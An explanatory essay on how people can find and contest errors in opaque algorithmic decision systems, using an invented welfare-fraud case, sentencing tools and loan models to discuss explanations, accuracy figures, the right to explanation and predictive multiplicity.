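# Finding and contesting errors in opaque decision systems, with welfare and sentencing as the main cases

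## What counts as an error, and why the affected person may not see it

A decision system is software that makes decisions about people or helps officials make them. Welfare agencies use such systems to work out who gets a benefit and whom to investigate for fraud. Courts and probation services use them to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, and banks and employers use them to assess applicants. Frota (2026), of the International Labour Office, sorts these systems into three kinds in *Social Protection Rights in the Age of Algorithmic Decision-Making*. Rules-based systems apply a fixed legal formula and predict nothing. Predictive scoring estimates an outcome from past data with a formula that a person can read. Machine-learning models derive their own rules from data and store them only as numerical weights.

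Any of these can produce a wrong decision, and the affected person often learns little beyond the outcome. Researchers, courts and official inquiries have asked whether anyone can find such errors without understanding the system, and what people can do when they cannot see which facts affected the decision. Their answers depend a good deal on what they mean by "error" and "opaque", so it helps to consider one case.

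### An invented claim

Dana, a hypothetical café worker, earned 2,000 a month from January to June. In July the café cut her hours and her pay fell to 600, so she claimed an income supplement that the law grants to anyone who earns less than 1,200 in a given month. On the form she entered her address, her employer and her monthly pay. The agency added what it could get from other public bodies, including her yearly earnings, past addresses and earlier spells without work.

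The following spring the agency ran a fraud check on all its claimants. The check produces a risk score, here a number that estimates how likely someone is to have cheated. Dana's score looked like this:

| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Tax-office earnings above the earnings she declared | 30 |
| Change of address in the past twelve months | 20 |
| Job in a trade where customers often pay cash | 15 |
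| More than six months without earnings in the past three years | 15 |
| **Total** | **80** |

The agency set the threshold at 70. A lower threshold would catch more fraud but also flag more honest claimants (false positives). Every case that scores 70 or more goes to an official. Dana's official has forty files that day, and her screen shows the total and the word "high", but not the items behind the total. The official stops Dana's supplement and orders repayment. The letter to Dana cites a section of the law, gives the amount and mentions "inconsistencies".

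In California's food assistance program, the notice claimants receive is often the only account they can see of how the agency applied the eligibility rules, according to *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025).

### Where the error can enter

Dana would fall below 70 if any one of the four items were removed, so a single fault is enough to put her at or above 70. There are at least six kinds of fault.

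One kind of error is a wrong fact. For example, the tax office may have credited her with the wages of another woman of the same name. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, list the usual causes: an employment status has changed, a credit history contains duplicate entries, or a public record belongs to a namesake. They add that the affected person typically knows only the details she entered herself.

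The tax figures could also be right and the rule wrong. Dana earned 15,600 over the year. The software divides this by twelve to get 1,300 a month, which is 700 more than the 600 she declared for October. But the law counts what she earned in each month, and she did earn 600 in October. The code works as its designers intended, but the rule they specified misstates the law.

Such departures can be small. *Catala* (2021), which presents a programming language for legal texts, describes how researchers wrote a new implementation of the French family benefit rules from 27 articles of the Social Security Code and compared it with an existing simulator. The simulator had missed an exception to the income cap for single-child families in overseas territories. Although its source code was public, only the comparison revealed the omission.

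A programming mistake is different because the designers stated the rule correctly. Suppose the points for a change of address lapse after twelve months. Dana moved fourteen months ago, but a faulty date comparison keeps the 20 points in her score. In practice, it can be hard to tell a bad rule from bad code. Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, in the textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, point out that programmers who receive a vague policy have to decide what it means, and so end up making policy.

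The agency's statistics on the cash trade may be sound, and perhaps café workers do under-declare more often than others, but Dana declares everything she earns, so the pattern doesn't hold for her. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) gives a medical example. A model predicts chronic fatigue for a vegan because vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but this man has thalassemia, a blood disorder whose patients tend to have too much iron. If the model is right 95% of the time, he has to show that his case is among the 5% it gets wrong. Better data may make such errors rarer, but an agency that predicts from past cases has to expect some.

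Dana's eight months without earnings were maternity leave. The score does not include sex, but counting months without earnings disadvantages women more. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) uses almost the same example, a rule that refuses benefits after more than six months of unemployment, to show that a fully legible rule can discriminate. An agency might also openly use a forbidden factor such as nationality. In both cases the prediction may be accurate, and the objection is that the law does not permit this basis for it. Whether a court would agree in a case of indirect discrimination like Dana's depends on the country and the agency's reasons.

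The sixth kind of error is the omission of a relevant fact because nobody asked for it. Suppose Dana did move recently, because a fire destroyed her building and the city rehoused her. A caseworker who heard this would probably disregard the 20 points, but the form has no box for it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report a home-care assessment in which the assessor answered a question about foot problems with "none" because the person was an amputee.

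Human review, in which an official examines the output and has the power to change it, could in principle catch all of these errors. Frota warns that the caseworker may lack the authority, time, information or incentive to catch them. Huang and Grote note that an official can also misuse a sound score or compensate for a bad one. This is one reason Narayanan (2026), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, wants researchers to study the whole organisation that makes the decision. He traces one group of well-known harms to missing safeguards such as explanation and appeal, especially in cases where agencies used flawed data to accuse people of welfare fraud.

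The six kinds of error also differ in what Dana would need in order to notice them. She would recognise a stranger's wages at a glance if someone showed her the record. She would have to know the twelve-month rule to spot the date fault, and the law to spot the averaging. She cannot check from her own case whether the statistics on cash trades are reliable.

### Three sources of opacity

Jenna Burrell, in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016), gives three reasons why people cannot see how a system reaches its results. Companies and states keep the system secret, most people lack the expertise to understand it, and some machine-learning models are too complex even for specialists to follow.

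People affected by a decision may not know that an algorithmic system was involved. Only 18% of countries require disclosure of the algorithmic systems that government uses, the lowest score of any indicator in the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026). The Netherlands, which keeps a public register, is an exception. Even when people know about a system, its owner may refuse to give details, arguing that they are trade secrets or that claimants would use them to "game" the system.

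Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, accept that gaming can do harm because it wastes effort and lets some people obtain benefits they should not have. But they object to accepting this argument for secrecy at face value, because secrecy can also hide mistakes and bias, and the body that asks for it has an interest in the answer. They also define gaming narrowly, excluding the use of information about the system to avoid an unjustified refusal. The distinction matters in Dana's case, since a fraudster who learns that a move takes 20 points off the score might hide one, but nobody can undo a maternity leave they have already taken.

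People can lack the expertise to contest a decision even when nothing about it is secret. Many poorer countries allocate aid by proxy means tests, which estimate a household's poverty from observable traits instead of measured income. Most of these tests use explicit formulas, so anyone with the data could reproduce the results. But Frota writes that households usually don't know the formulas, or find them too complex to contest on the merits.

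When people call a system a "black box", they usually mean that it is too complex to understand. Rystrøm and colleagues observe that thousands of intersecting hand-written rules can also exceed what a person can grasp. Scholars disagree about how far complexity excuses an agency for disclosing nothing. Engineers can print a machine-learning model's weights, so Frota goes too far in holding that its inner parameters cannot be observed at all, although Dana could not learn from the printout why she was flagged. Cofone and Strandburg think that people overstate technical opacity, because an agency can disclose the training data, main design choices and error rates of even the most inscrutable model.

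Dana's score has none of this complexity. It takes four additions, which a child could check. But it is opaque to Dana because the agency doesn't share the table and never told her that a score exists. It is also opaque to the official, who sees only the total, but clear to the analyst who wrote it. Opacity depends on what a particular person can see of the system, so simplifying the formula doesn't help someone who never sees it.

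The agency may also have kept no record, a more mundane obstacle that Burrell's three sources leave out. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) points out that nobody can contest a rule or an input that was never written down. If the agency overwrites its tax data every month, even its own analyst cannot reconstruct Dana's 80 points a year later.

### Interpretable models and explanations after the fact

An interpretable model, such as Dana's table, is one whose workings a person can follow from input to output. The label describes how the model is built and doesn't guarantee that it is easy to follow or that its rules are right. Rule lists and decision trees get harder to follow as they grow, as *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) notes about lending models. The averaging of yearly earnings is easy to read but contrary to the law.

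If the agency replaced the table with a large machine-learning model, it could no longer show Dana the calculation in a form she could follow. It could still offer a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces afterwards. LIME, a widely used method, makes many slightly altered copies of a person's file, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights in that sum serve as the explanation, but the sum may not match how the model treats files similar to Dana's.

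*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) objects that post-hoc explanations approximate a system's outputs and have no formal connection to how it reaches them. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) argues that a reader can deduce nothing definite from current explanations of single decisions unless the developer vouches that the decision function is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin concluded in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models instead. *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing* (2025) reports her argument that these models can perform about as well as black boxes when the data are well prepared and the features are meaningful.

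A counterfactual explanation names a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision, without describing how the system works. Dana might read, "If you had not moved in the past year, we would not have flagged your claim." Given the table, that is true, but the same is true of each of the other three items, so the agency can choose which one to mention. If Dana actually moved fourteen months ago, she has found an error that she would not have learned about if the agency had mentioned the cash trade instead.

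### Contestation, recourse and justification

How useful an explanation is depends on what Dana wants to do with it. She might use it for contestation, which means challenging a past decision as wrong so that someone reviews or reverses it, or for recourse, which means accepting the decision and changing her circumstances to get a better one next time. Huang and Grote call recourse cooperative and contestation adversarial, because an agency that helps Dana find its mistake may lose trust or face liability.

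Recourse and contestation need different information. Advice for recourse should name things Dana can change, such as her job, while grounds for contestation are often things she cannot change or should not have to, such as her sex or a namesake's wages. If the wages on her file belong to someone else, advising her to leave the café would be useless and would put the burden of the agency's error on her.

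Huang and Grote would require Dana to show only a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. Freiesleben and colleagues would require evidence that should lead the agency, by its own standards, to reverse the decision, and they define a correct decision formally for that purpose. Much of their disagreement about what explanations can do comes from this difference in how much evidence they require. For example, an odd-looking explanation may justify reviewing Dana's file without proving that she should get her money back.

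Justification, in Huang and Grote's sense, concerns whether the system as a whole is reliable, has a legitimate purpose and treats groups fairly. Developers and authorities bear the burden of showing this, and the evidence is the system's overall track record. Whether a system is justified and whether it is right about a particular person are separate questions. A fraud check with an excellent record can still be wrong about Dana, and a court could strike down the whole check even though some of the people it flagged had cheated.

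### Why fixed rules belong here

Many of the best-known failures involved no machine learning. Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against benefit recipients by averaging their yearly income. There was "no AI used at all" in it, according to the director of the Centre for Augmented Reasoning (2023), an Adelaide research centre. Flawed but conventional software helped convict hundreds of British postmasters of theft or fraud. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan observe that people often blame machine learning for harms that ordinary software causes, and that those harms are no less serious.

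Fixed formulas and learned models belong in the same inquiry because the affected person is in much the same position with either. Dana's score involves no learning, yet all six errors can occur in it. But evidence about one kind of system may not apply to another. In a sample of highly cited public-administration research, Rystrøm and colleagues found that 31% of papers motivated their work with a different kind of system from the one they studied, and 41% drew broader conclusions than the studied system supported. The remedies can differ too. A legal review of the rule may be enough for a formula that misstates the law, but Frota argues that people may need a learned model's error rates or an audit of its training data before they can challenge it.

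## The argument that finding errors requires seeing inside the system

Critics of opaque decision systems often hold that nobody can find the errors without looking inside. Put together from several authors, the argument runs like this:

1. When a system decides about a person, the truth about that person is often unknown.
2. The decision affects which truths come to light later.
3. The system's average accuracy does not show whether it was right about this person.
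4. So anyone who wants to show an error in one case needs access to the inputs, to the rule, or to both.

The agency in the invented example scores Dana because it does not know whether she cheated, but somebody could look up what she was paid in October. A judge cannot check whether a defendant will reoffend over the next two years, because that is still in the future.

If Dana kept her payslips and bank statements, she can disprove the accusation by showing that she declared her pay correctly, without learning anything about the score. The argument therefore needs an exception for cases where someone can establish the truth independently. In practice the exception is smaller than it looks, because Dana has to know what the agency accuses her of before she can collect the right papers, and her letter mentions only "inconsistencies".

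### What 94.7% accuracy means for a flagged claimant

Suppose the agency handles 100,000 claims, including 2,000 from people who were not entitled to the money. Its software flags 80% of those 2,000 claims and 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 |
| Correct claims | 4,900 | 93,100 | 98,000 |
| **Total** | **6,500** | **93,500** | **100,000** |

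The software gets 94,700 claims right, flagging 1,600 wrong ones and leaving 93,100 correct ones alone. That makes it 94.7% accurate, whereas software that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate. Of its 6,500 flags, 4,900, or 75%, are false positives. Correct claims outnumber wrong ones by 49 to 1, so even 5% of the correct claims is about three times as many as 80% of the wrong ones.

A model that is 95% accurate overall can be wrong about far more than 5% of the people it flags, because the accuracy figure also covers the large majority it correctly does not flag. In the agency's case, three in four flags are wrong. Huang and Grote wrote of a man who must show that he belongs to the 5% of cases that a 95%-accurate model gets wrong, which makes his task sound harder than it may be. If a serious possibility of error is enough to start a review, as they propose, all 6,500 flagged claimants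 should get one.

But the 75% does not show that the software was wrong about Dana, because the same figure applies to the 1,600 people who did claim money they were not entitled to. To tell her apart from them, someone has to look at something specific to her case.

### Results that exist only for flagged people

The agency doesn't have the table above. It knows that it flagged 6,500 claims, and it knows what its investigators concluded about them. Suppose it writes to all 6,500, asks them to document earnings from several years ago, and treats anyone who fails to do so as having cheated. The 1,600 people with wrong claims cannot clear themselves. Some of the 4,900 honest people can, but others have moved, lost their payslips or not understood the letter. The agency's success rate then depends on how many honest people fail to answer:

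| Honest flagged claimants who do not clear themselves | Cases recorded as fraud | Recorded share of correct flags | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 2,580 | 40% | 25% |
| 60% | 4,540 | 70% | 25% |
| 90% | 6,010 | 92% | 25% |

In the 60% row, the agency's records contain 1,960 mistaken flags. They contain no missed fraud, because nobody checked the 93,500 claims that the software didn't flag. By these records, the software is 98% accurate and catches every wrong claim. A more confusing letter would raise the recorded accuracy further. If the agency then trains a new model on its results, the training data will label 2,940 honest people as fraudulent and 400 people with wrong claims as honest.

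The agency could estimate the share of flags that are correct by drawing a random sample of flagged claims and having its investigators establish the facts themselves, without treating a claimant's failure to reply as evidence against them. A sample of 1,000 would give an estimate accurate to within about three percentage points. The number of missed cases is harder to estimate, because 1,000 unflagged claims would contain only about four wrong ones. These checks can reveal how often the system errs without anyone having to understand the software, although the sample settles only the cases in it.

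In some fields the decision prevents the predicted outcome from occurring. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, no one will find out whether that defendant would have reoffended. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, describe the same problem in medicine. They imagine a program that correctly rates cancers as more severe in patients who live near a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed and the extra risk is gone, but the program still overrates the severity of these patients' cancers, and some have unnecessary surgery. Once surgeons have removed a tumour, it is hard to tell whether it would have done any harm. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials can expose such overtreatment, but a court would find it difficult to justify releasing high-scoring defendants at random.

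### Trusting a system for its track record

Some philosophers think people can rely on a system that nobody understands if it has proved reliable. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue this for medicine. They begin with a problem for programs that explain a black box by drawing a heatmap or a decision tree. The doctor needs a reason to believe that the drawing accurately represents how the black box works, and the explaining program may be just as opaque as the black box.

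Their alternative is computational reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing a result if a reliable process produced it. A doctor may trust a program's chemotherapy dose because the program gives trustworthy doses most of the time. Four sorts of evidence count towards reliability: tests against known solutions and experimental data, checks that the results are not an artefact of how the model was built, the program's history of successes and failures in use, and the judgement of experts.

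Durán and Jongsma want doctors to weigh an algorithm's output instead of following it blindly, even when they have good reason to believe it. They give the example of an algorithm that predicts a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because of the side effects, and both groups would say they were putting safety first. Dana's official cannot weigh the output in this way because the official sees only a total.

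A bigger difficulty for welfare and sentencing is that a track record is only as reliable as the way it was compiled. Doctors can often verify the output of a skin-cancer program, as Durán and Jongsma note. But the agency would validate its software against its own investigations, which could produce a 70% success rate for software that is correct for 25% of the people it flags.

An agency also can't safely rely on a system's record in another place. Wang, Han and colleagues (2020) built models to predict reoffending from data on Broward County, Florida, and on Kentucky (*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning*). Models built for one place tended to do worse in the other, and the researchers recommend training models locally and updating them over time.

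Huang and Grote cite the philosopher of science Eamon Duede for the view that opacity is irrelevant to whether a model is reliable, but he defends a narrower claim. In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022), Duede describes mathematicians who suspected a link between the geometric and algebraic properties of knots. They trained a neural network to predict one from the other. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% by chance, so they concluded that a link probably existed. They then worked out which geometric properties mattered most and used these to formulate a conjecture. The network's opacity did no harm because the mathematicians had to justify the result independently, with a proof.

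Duede thinks people usually need access to a network's logic once they treat its output itself as the finding or base a high-stakes decision on it. In his view, the network's accuracy on test data typically falls short of what most disciplines accept as justification for these uses. So he is closer to the critics of opaque systems than to Durán and Jongsma.

His distinction also applies to fraud checks. A flag could serve the same purpose as the mathematicians' conjecture if it sends an investigator to Dana's file, and the investigator then establishes from wage records whether she cheated. The finding would not depend on the score, though Dana might still object that the software picked her out for an unlawful reason. The harm comes when the official stops her supplement because of the flag alone.

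### Officials are opaque too

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, suspect critics of a double standard, since people are often mistaken about their own motives and make up reasons afterwards. The paper quotes a researcher who says that human credit checkers decide largely on the first few seconds and on how much they like the applicant. Zerilli and colleagues also criticise a House of Lords committee that in 2018 wanted to keep AI systems with a substantial effect on people's lives out of use until the systems could produce a full explanation of their decisions. They argue that this rule could keep better tools out of the fields that have most to gain from them.

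Zerilli and colleagues would explain software's decisions at the level we use for people's, without insisting on its "innards". When Mary stays at home on a Saturday night, they write, we explain it by saying that she is saving up to buy a home, not by describing her neurons.

Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, replies that human opacity is at least familiar. Human minds evolved slowly in similar environments, so people err in fairly predictable ways. Opaque AI systems change quickly, learn from very different data and may discriminate in new ways that are harder to find. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in two kinds of situation. Hill gives no example of the new discrimination he fears. His reply is somewhat persuasive for a model that an agency keeps retraining, but hardly at all for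 Dana's score, which is four lines in a table and much more stable than the average official.

Dana wants to know what wages the software attributed to her and what it did with them, not to see the equivalent of a brain scan. She could reasonably put the same questions to an official who had worked out the result by hand. Zerilli and colleagues agree with her on this. They favour some right to an explanation, and they write that one cannot appeal a decision without knowing its bases. Their objection counts against demands to inspect a model's weights, but not against demands to see its inputs and rules.

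They also argue that bias from bad data is easier to fix in software than prejudice is in people, because correcting the data corrects the output. That is probably true of an error such as a namesake's wages, but someone has to see the wages before the data can be corrected.

### What a layperson can do with an explanation

Even if the agency sends Dana everything, she may not know what to make of it. Huang and Grote report two recent versions of this objection. Taylor (2024) argues that explanations of algorithmic decisions can be insensitive to context or miss what made the difference. Grote and Paulo (2025) argue that reading them correctly requires a knowledge of statistics and of the field that laypeople can't be expected to have. Taylor would shift attention to the effects of such systems on society, and Grote and Paulo would have independent institutions establish that the systems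 are safe. In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) deny that people have a right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. Huang and Grote object that all of these proposals take away the individual's own role.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) is an influential defence of the right. It recalls the teachers in Washington, D.C., who lost their jobs after a complex, proprietary model rated their performance, and who could find nobody to explain why. For Vredenburgh, a right must protect a weighty interest that is under threat, be necessary for protecting it, and not impose too great a burden. The interest here is what she calls informed self-advocacy. People need to be able to influence the rules they live under, plan their lives by them and get mistakes corrected. This interest is weighty in institutions that people cannot avoid, such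 as courts and welfare agencies.

To show that explanations are necessary, Vredenburgh considers whether evidence of a fault would be enough. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skill jobs for which he was qualified, and every employer turned him down. A friend told him that he had scored "red", the lowest result, on a personality test. His father, a retired lawyer, saw possible discrimination and filed a complaint. Vredenburgh argues that most people don't have a father who can do this. Someone who learns that an employer rejected her over her credit score is unlikely to know that the employer was using it to judge whether she was trustworthy, or that it is a doubtful measure of trustworthiness. She needs to know the reasons behind the rule as well as the rule itself.

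The objection about laypeople then becomes a practical one. Simple explanations may leave out what matters, most people can't understand detailed ones, and tailoring explanations to each person would overburden the agency. Vredenburgh proposes that agencies disclose their rules in general terms, give the reasons for them, and provide free experts to help people use this information. Caseworkers in Indiana gave this kind of help before the state tried automating its welfare eligibility checks. A state senator complained that people then received notices of "failure to cooperate" and had no one to call to find out which document or signature was missing.

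Robodebt is Vredenburgh's best evidence that general rules can be enough. Once campaigners had publicised the averaging, people with irregular work could see what had gone wrong without details of their own file, because they already knew when they had worked. But that rule was short and applied to everyone in the same way. For complicated models she suggests, among other techniques, a simpler model that experts have tested for agreement with the original. This has the same problem as average accuracy, because the simpler model can agree with the original almost everywhere and still differ in the rare case where the original goes wrong. She accepts that some systems may only allow abstract and somewhat inaccurate descriptions. If the stakes are high and the system allocates harms or entitlements, she would rule out opaque procedures that give people no chance to learn how to comply.

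Vredenburgh also observes that American discrimination law uses statistical patterns because unfairness is difficult to detect in a single case. An adviser who handles many files may notice a pattern that no claimant could see in her own. This partly answers the objection about laypeople, but it also limits the argument for looking inside the system, since some wrongs show up only across many decisions. Even if Karlan and Kugelberg are correct about rights and the agency owes Dana nothing, she still has the practical problem that she can't spot a stranger's wages in a record she has never seen.

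### Models that people can read from the start

Cynthia Rudin's solution is to avoid building black boxes. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) criticise COMPAS, a commercial risk score used across the American justice system. COMPAS draws on 137 variables from a questionnaire, and mistakes are common when so much data is entered by hand. These mistakes are harder to find in a complicated model than in a simple one. Because the formula is secret, outsiders cannot recalculate a particular defendant's score. Rudin and colleagues cite documented cases in which wrong criminal records produced wrong scores and the defendants had no way to correct them after the decision.

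For reoffending, the evidence suggests that interpretable models predict about as well as black-box ones, despite the usual objection that readable models are less accurate. Zerilli and colleagues say that deep networks tend to outperform more inspectable methods. But when Wang, Han and colleagues, including Rudin, tried to predict six types of crime over six months and over two years, black-box models did not do significantly better than interpretable ones on any of the twelve problems. Some of the interpretable models fit into a table on a single page. The study covers criminal records in two places and doesn't show that the same holds for welfare fraud, but it does put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that a court needs an unreadable model for accuracy.

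However, making a model readable does not ensure that anyone finds its errors. Rudin and colleagues mention that faulty data has gone unnoticed in transparent scoring systems too. In at least one case, anyone with the right records could have checked the score, but the faulty data led to the release of a dangerous person who committed a murder while on bail.

### Necessary, sufficient or merely helpful

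Someone who says that finding errors "requires" interpretability could mean that it is necessary, that it is sufficient, or just that it helps.

Finding errors does not always require seeing inside the system. Huang and Grote discuss a mortgage applicant whose bank holds outdated figures on her debts. The easiest remedy is to show her the record and ask whether it is correct, which works just as well if the model is a black box. Payslips can also disprove an accusation, and random samples can reveal an error rate, without anyone inspecting the model. The argument does support a need for access when nobody can independently establish the truth about a person. Someone must then see the inputs or the rule to show that the decision was wrong, though this could be an adviser or a judge instead of the affected person. Interpretability matters when the complaint is about how a learned model weighed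 the facts, because the rule in such a model exists only as weights. Whether a post-hoc explanation can substitute for a readable rule is a technical question that depends on what such explanations guarantee.

The argument does not imply that interpretability is sufficient for finding errors. The bail case is evidence that it isn't, and so is Dana's own score, which nobody checked even though it is easy to read.

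The argument is a good reason to think that interpretability helps. With the table in front of her, Dana could see that 20 of her points came from a move fourteen months ago and ask how long those points last. How much interpretability helps in practice depends on whether people notice mistakes when they can read the model, and only experiments can settle that.

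## What evidence would show that one decision was wrong

Even if Dana learns how a decision about her was made, the information may explain the decision without showing that anything was wrong with it. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) argues that research on algorithmic accountability has confused "why this decision?" with "was it correct?".

Judging whether a decision was correct requires a standard, and Freiesleben and colleagues use the decision maker's own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. The researchers ask what evidence should persuade the bank or the school to reverse a decision, given those aims, and leave aside whether the aims are good. They expect people to settle most disputes by negotiation rather than in court, and an institution that is serious about its aims should reverse a decision when evidence shows that the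 decision failed to meet them.

### Three versions of one decision

Their main example is a loan, so suppose that Dana, who has lost her supplement, asks a bank for one. Let y be 1 if she would repay it and 0 if she would not, and let a decision of 1 mean approval and 0 refusal. There are then three decisions to tell apart:

- The decision that matches the truth is d* = y.
- The decision that her true features warrant is d(x) = 1 if p(x) > τ, and 0 otherwise.
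- The decision that the bank makes is d̂(x̃) = 1 if p̂(x̃) > τ, and 0 otherwise.

Here x stands for Dana's true features, such as her income and debts, and p(x) for the probability that someone with those features repays. The bank chooses the threshold τ, say 0.8. It doesn't know x or p for certain, so it uses the features in its records, x̃, and a model's estimate of p, written p̂. If people with Dana's features repay 85% of the time but the model gives her 72%, the bank refuses a loan it should have approved by its own threshold.

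A threshold of 0.8 also means that the bank knowingly refuses many people who would have repaid. Those refusals don't match the truth, but the applicants' features justify them. Conversely, if Dana lost her job and defaulted, the bank's refusal would match the truth even though it rested on a bad estimate.

Freiesleben and colleagues distinguish four levels at which someone can challenge a decision. The table lists them from the strongest grounds for reversal to the weakest.

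| Level | What is wrong | Evidence that can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Normative contestability | The decision doesn't match the truth about the person | Overlooked facts |
| Epistemic contestability | The decision isn't the one her true features warrant | Wrong input values, or conflicting answers from equally good models |
| Somewhere contestability | The model makes a wrong decision about her or about someone with similar features | A counterfactual or an anchor that conflicts with a correct intuition |
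| Somewhere inaccuracy | The model's probability is off for her or for someone with similar features | A LIME explanation that conflicts with a correct intuition |

The "someone" in the lower two rows may be hypothetical. If the bank's records are correct, a wrong decision about Dana is also a wrong decision in her neighbourhood, and any wrong decision there implies a wrong probability. Neither inference works in reverse. Most models are wrong somewhere, so a mistake in Dana's neighbourhood is only weak evidence that the decision about her was wrong.

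When a bank decides on a loan, nobody can yet observe whether the borrower will repay. In the fraud check, however, Dana's payslips can show whether she declared her pay correctly.

### What explanations can prove

Many researchers expect explanations to help people contest decisions. Freiesleben and colleagues trace the most detailed version of this idea to Selbst and Barocas (2018), who propose that people compare an explanation with their own intuitions. A loan applicant who learns that asking for a bigger loan would have improved her chances will probably conclude the model is faulty. Freiesleben and colleagues assume such intuitions are correct and ask what follows.

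A program that generates counterfactuals looks for the smallest change to an applicant's features that would flip the decision. Researchers ran one on the German Credit dataset, which contains 1,000 loans, 700 of them good. A decision tree had refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344, but it would have approved a request for 1,382. The tree was right only 68% of the time, while approving everybody would have been right about 70% of the time. Intuitively, people with nearly identical features should get the same decision, though there are exceptions, such as a lender having to refuse someone of 17 and accept someone of 18. If that intuition holds for this applicant, the tree has made a mistake about one of the two requests.

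The mistake may be the approval, as a constructed example in the paper shows. A bank sees one feature, x, which runs from 0 to 1, and the true probability of repayment is equal to it, so p(x) = x. The threshold is 0.5. The bank's model is badly wrong. It estimates the probability as 2x for anyone below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for everyone else, so its estimates rise to 1 in the middle and then fall back to 0. An applicant at 0.20 receives a counterfactual at 0.26:

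| | Applicant | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Feature x | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| True probability of repayment | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Decision the features warrant | Refuse | Refuse |
| Model's estimate | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Bank's decision | Refuse | Approve |

The applicant is right that the two cases deserve the same decision and that the bank has made a mistake. But the mistake is approving people at 0.26, so the bank would refuse both if it corrected its model.

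LIME, with its weighted sum, appeals to a different intuition. People expect some features to push in one direction, so that a higher income, for example, never hurts. A weight with the wrong sign may mean that the model violates this expectation, or only that the weighted sum fits the model badly. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that the model must be inaccurate somewhere nearby if the average squared gap between the sum and the model is smaller than the variance of that feature's own term in the sum. (The proof assumes that LIME varies the features independently of one another.)

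Even then the decision can be right. Suppose an applicant at the same imaginary bank has x = 0.60. LIME fits the model perfectly there and shows that the estimated probability falls by 2 for each unit of x, when the true probability rises by 1. The model therefore has the direction wrong, and almost all its probabilities nearby are wrong too. Yet the bank correctly approves everyone with x between 0.5 and 0.7.

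Anchors, a third method, looks for a short list of conditions that are enough to determine the model's output. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) defines a list's precision as how often sampled cases that meet its conditions get the same output as the person. In a restaurant review example from *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), four words together led a model to rate the review as positive with a precision of 0.97, whereas LIME would have given every word a weight.

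An anchor can conflict with a belief about what should be sufficient for a loan. Suppose an anchor with a precision of 0.97 shows that the bank refuses people who want long loans and have little in their current accounts. Suppose also that people with large savings should get a loan. The bank approves only 3% of the sampled neighbours who meet the anchor's conditions, so if more than 3% of these neighbours have large savings, the bank must be wrongly refusing some of those with large savings.

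This can prove an error in the applicant's own case, not only in a nearby one. If the belief about savings is correct and she has large savings, the bank is wrong about her too. In the paper's counterexample for Anchors, the person does not meet the intuition's conditions. For someone who does, the intuition establishes the error without the anchor, but the intuition itself must be proved. That may be hard, because large debts can outweigh even a very high salary.

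### When equally good models disagree

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, used the term "predictive multiplicity" for cases where about equally accurate models make conflicting predictions. In their smallest example, 100 people fall into four groups of 25. Each of four models gets a different group wrong, so all four are 75% accurate and accuracy gives no reason to choose between them. Yet any two of them disagree about 50 people, and each person gets a wrong answer from exactly one model.

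Freiesleben and colleagues use such disagreement to estimate how likely a wrong decision is. Suppose the bank trains 100 equally good models, and 37 of them would approve Dana's loan while 63 would refuse it. If her features warrant approval, 63 models are wrong about her. If they warrant refusal, 37 are. Either way, a model drawn at random from the hundred has a probability of at least 0.37 of being wrong. The general bound is the smaller of the two shares:

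θ = min{share that approve, share that refuse}

In the example with four models, θ is 0.25 for everybody, which is also the exact probability of error.

This number describes only a random draw whose result isn't yet known. Once the bank has refused Dana, its model must be one of the 63 that refuse her, and those 63 are either all right about her or all wrong. The probability that this refusal is wrong is the probability that her features warrant approval, given everything the bank knows, which the theorem doesn't give. The majority for refusal may be some evidence that the refusal is right, but the models were trained on the same data and can make the same mistakes, so their results aren't 100 independent pieces of evidence.

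The bound is also the same whether Dana's decision matches the majority of models or the minority. If 63 models approved her and the bank used one of the 37 that refused, she would have a much better complaint, but θ would still be 0.37. Since θ is the smaller share, it cannot exceed 0.5, so it cannot show by itself that an error is more likely than not.

A θ of zero doesn't show that the bank's decision was right either. The theorem assumes correct inputs, and if Dana's file contains a namesake's debts, all 100 models may wrongly refuse her. The bank may also have trained models that are too alike, so Freiesleben and colleagues want it to draw the models at random from those it could plausibly have used, without looking at the applicant's features.

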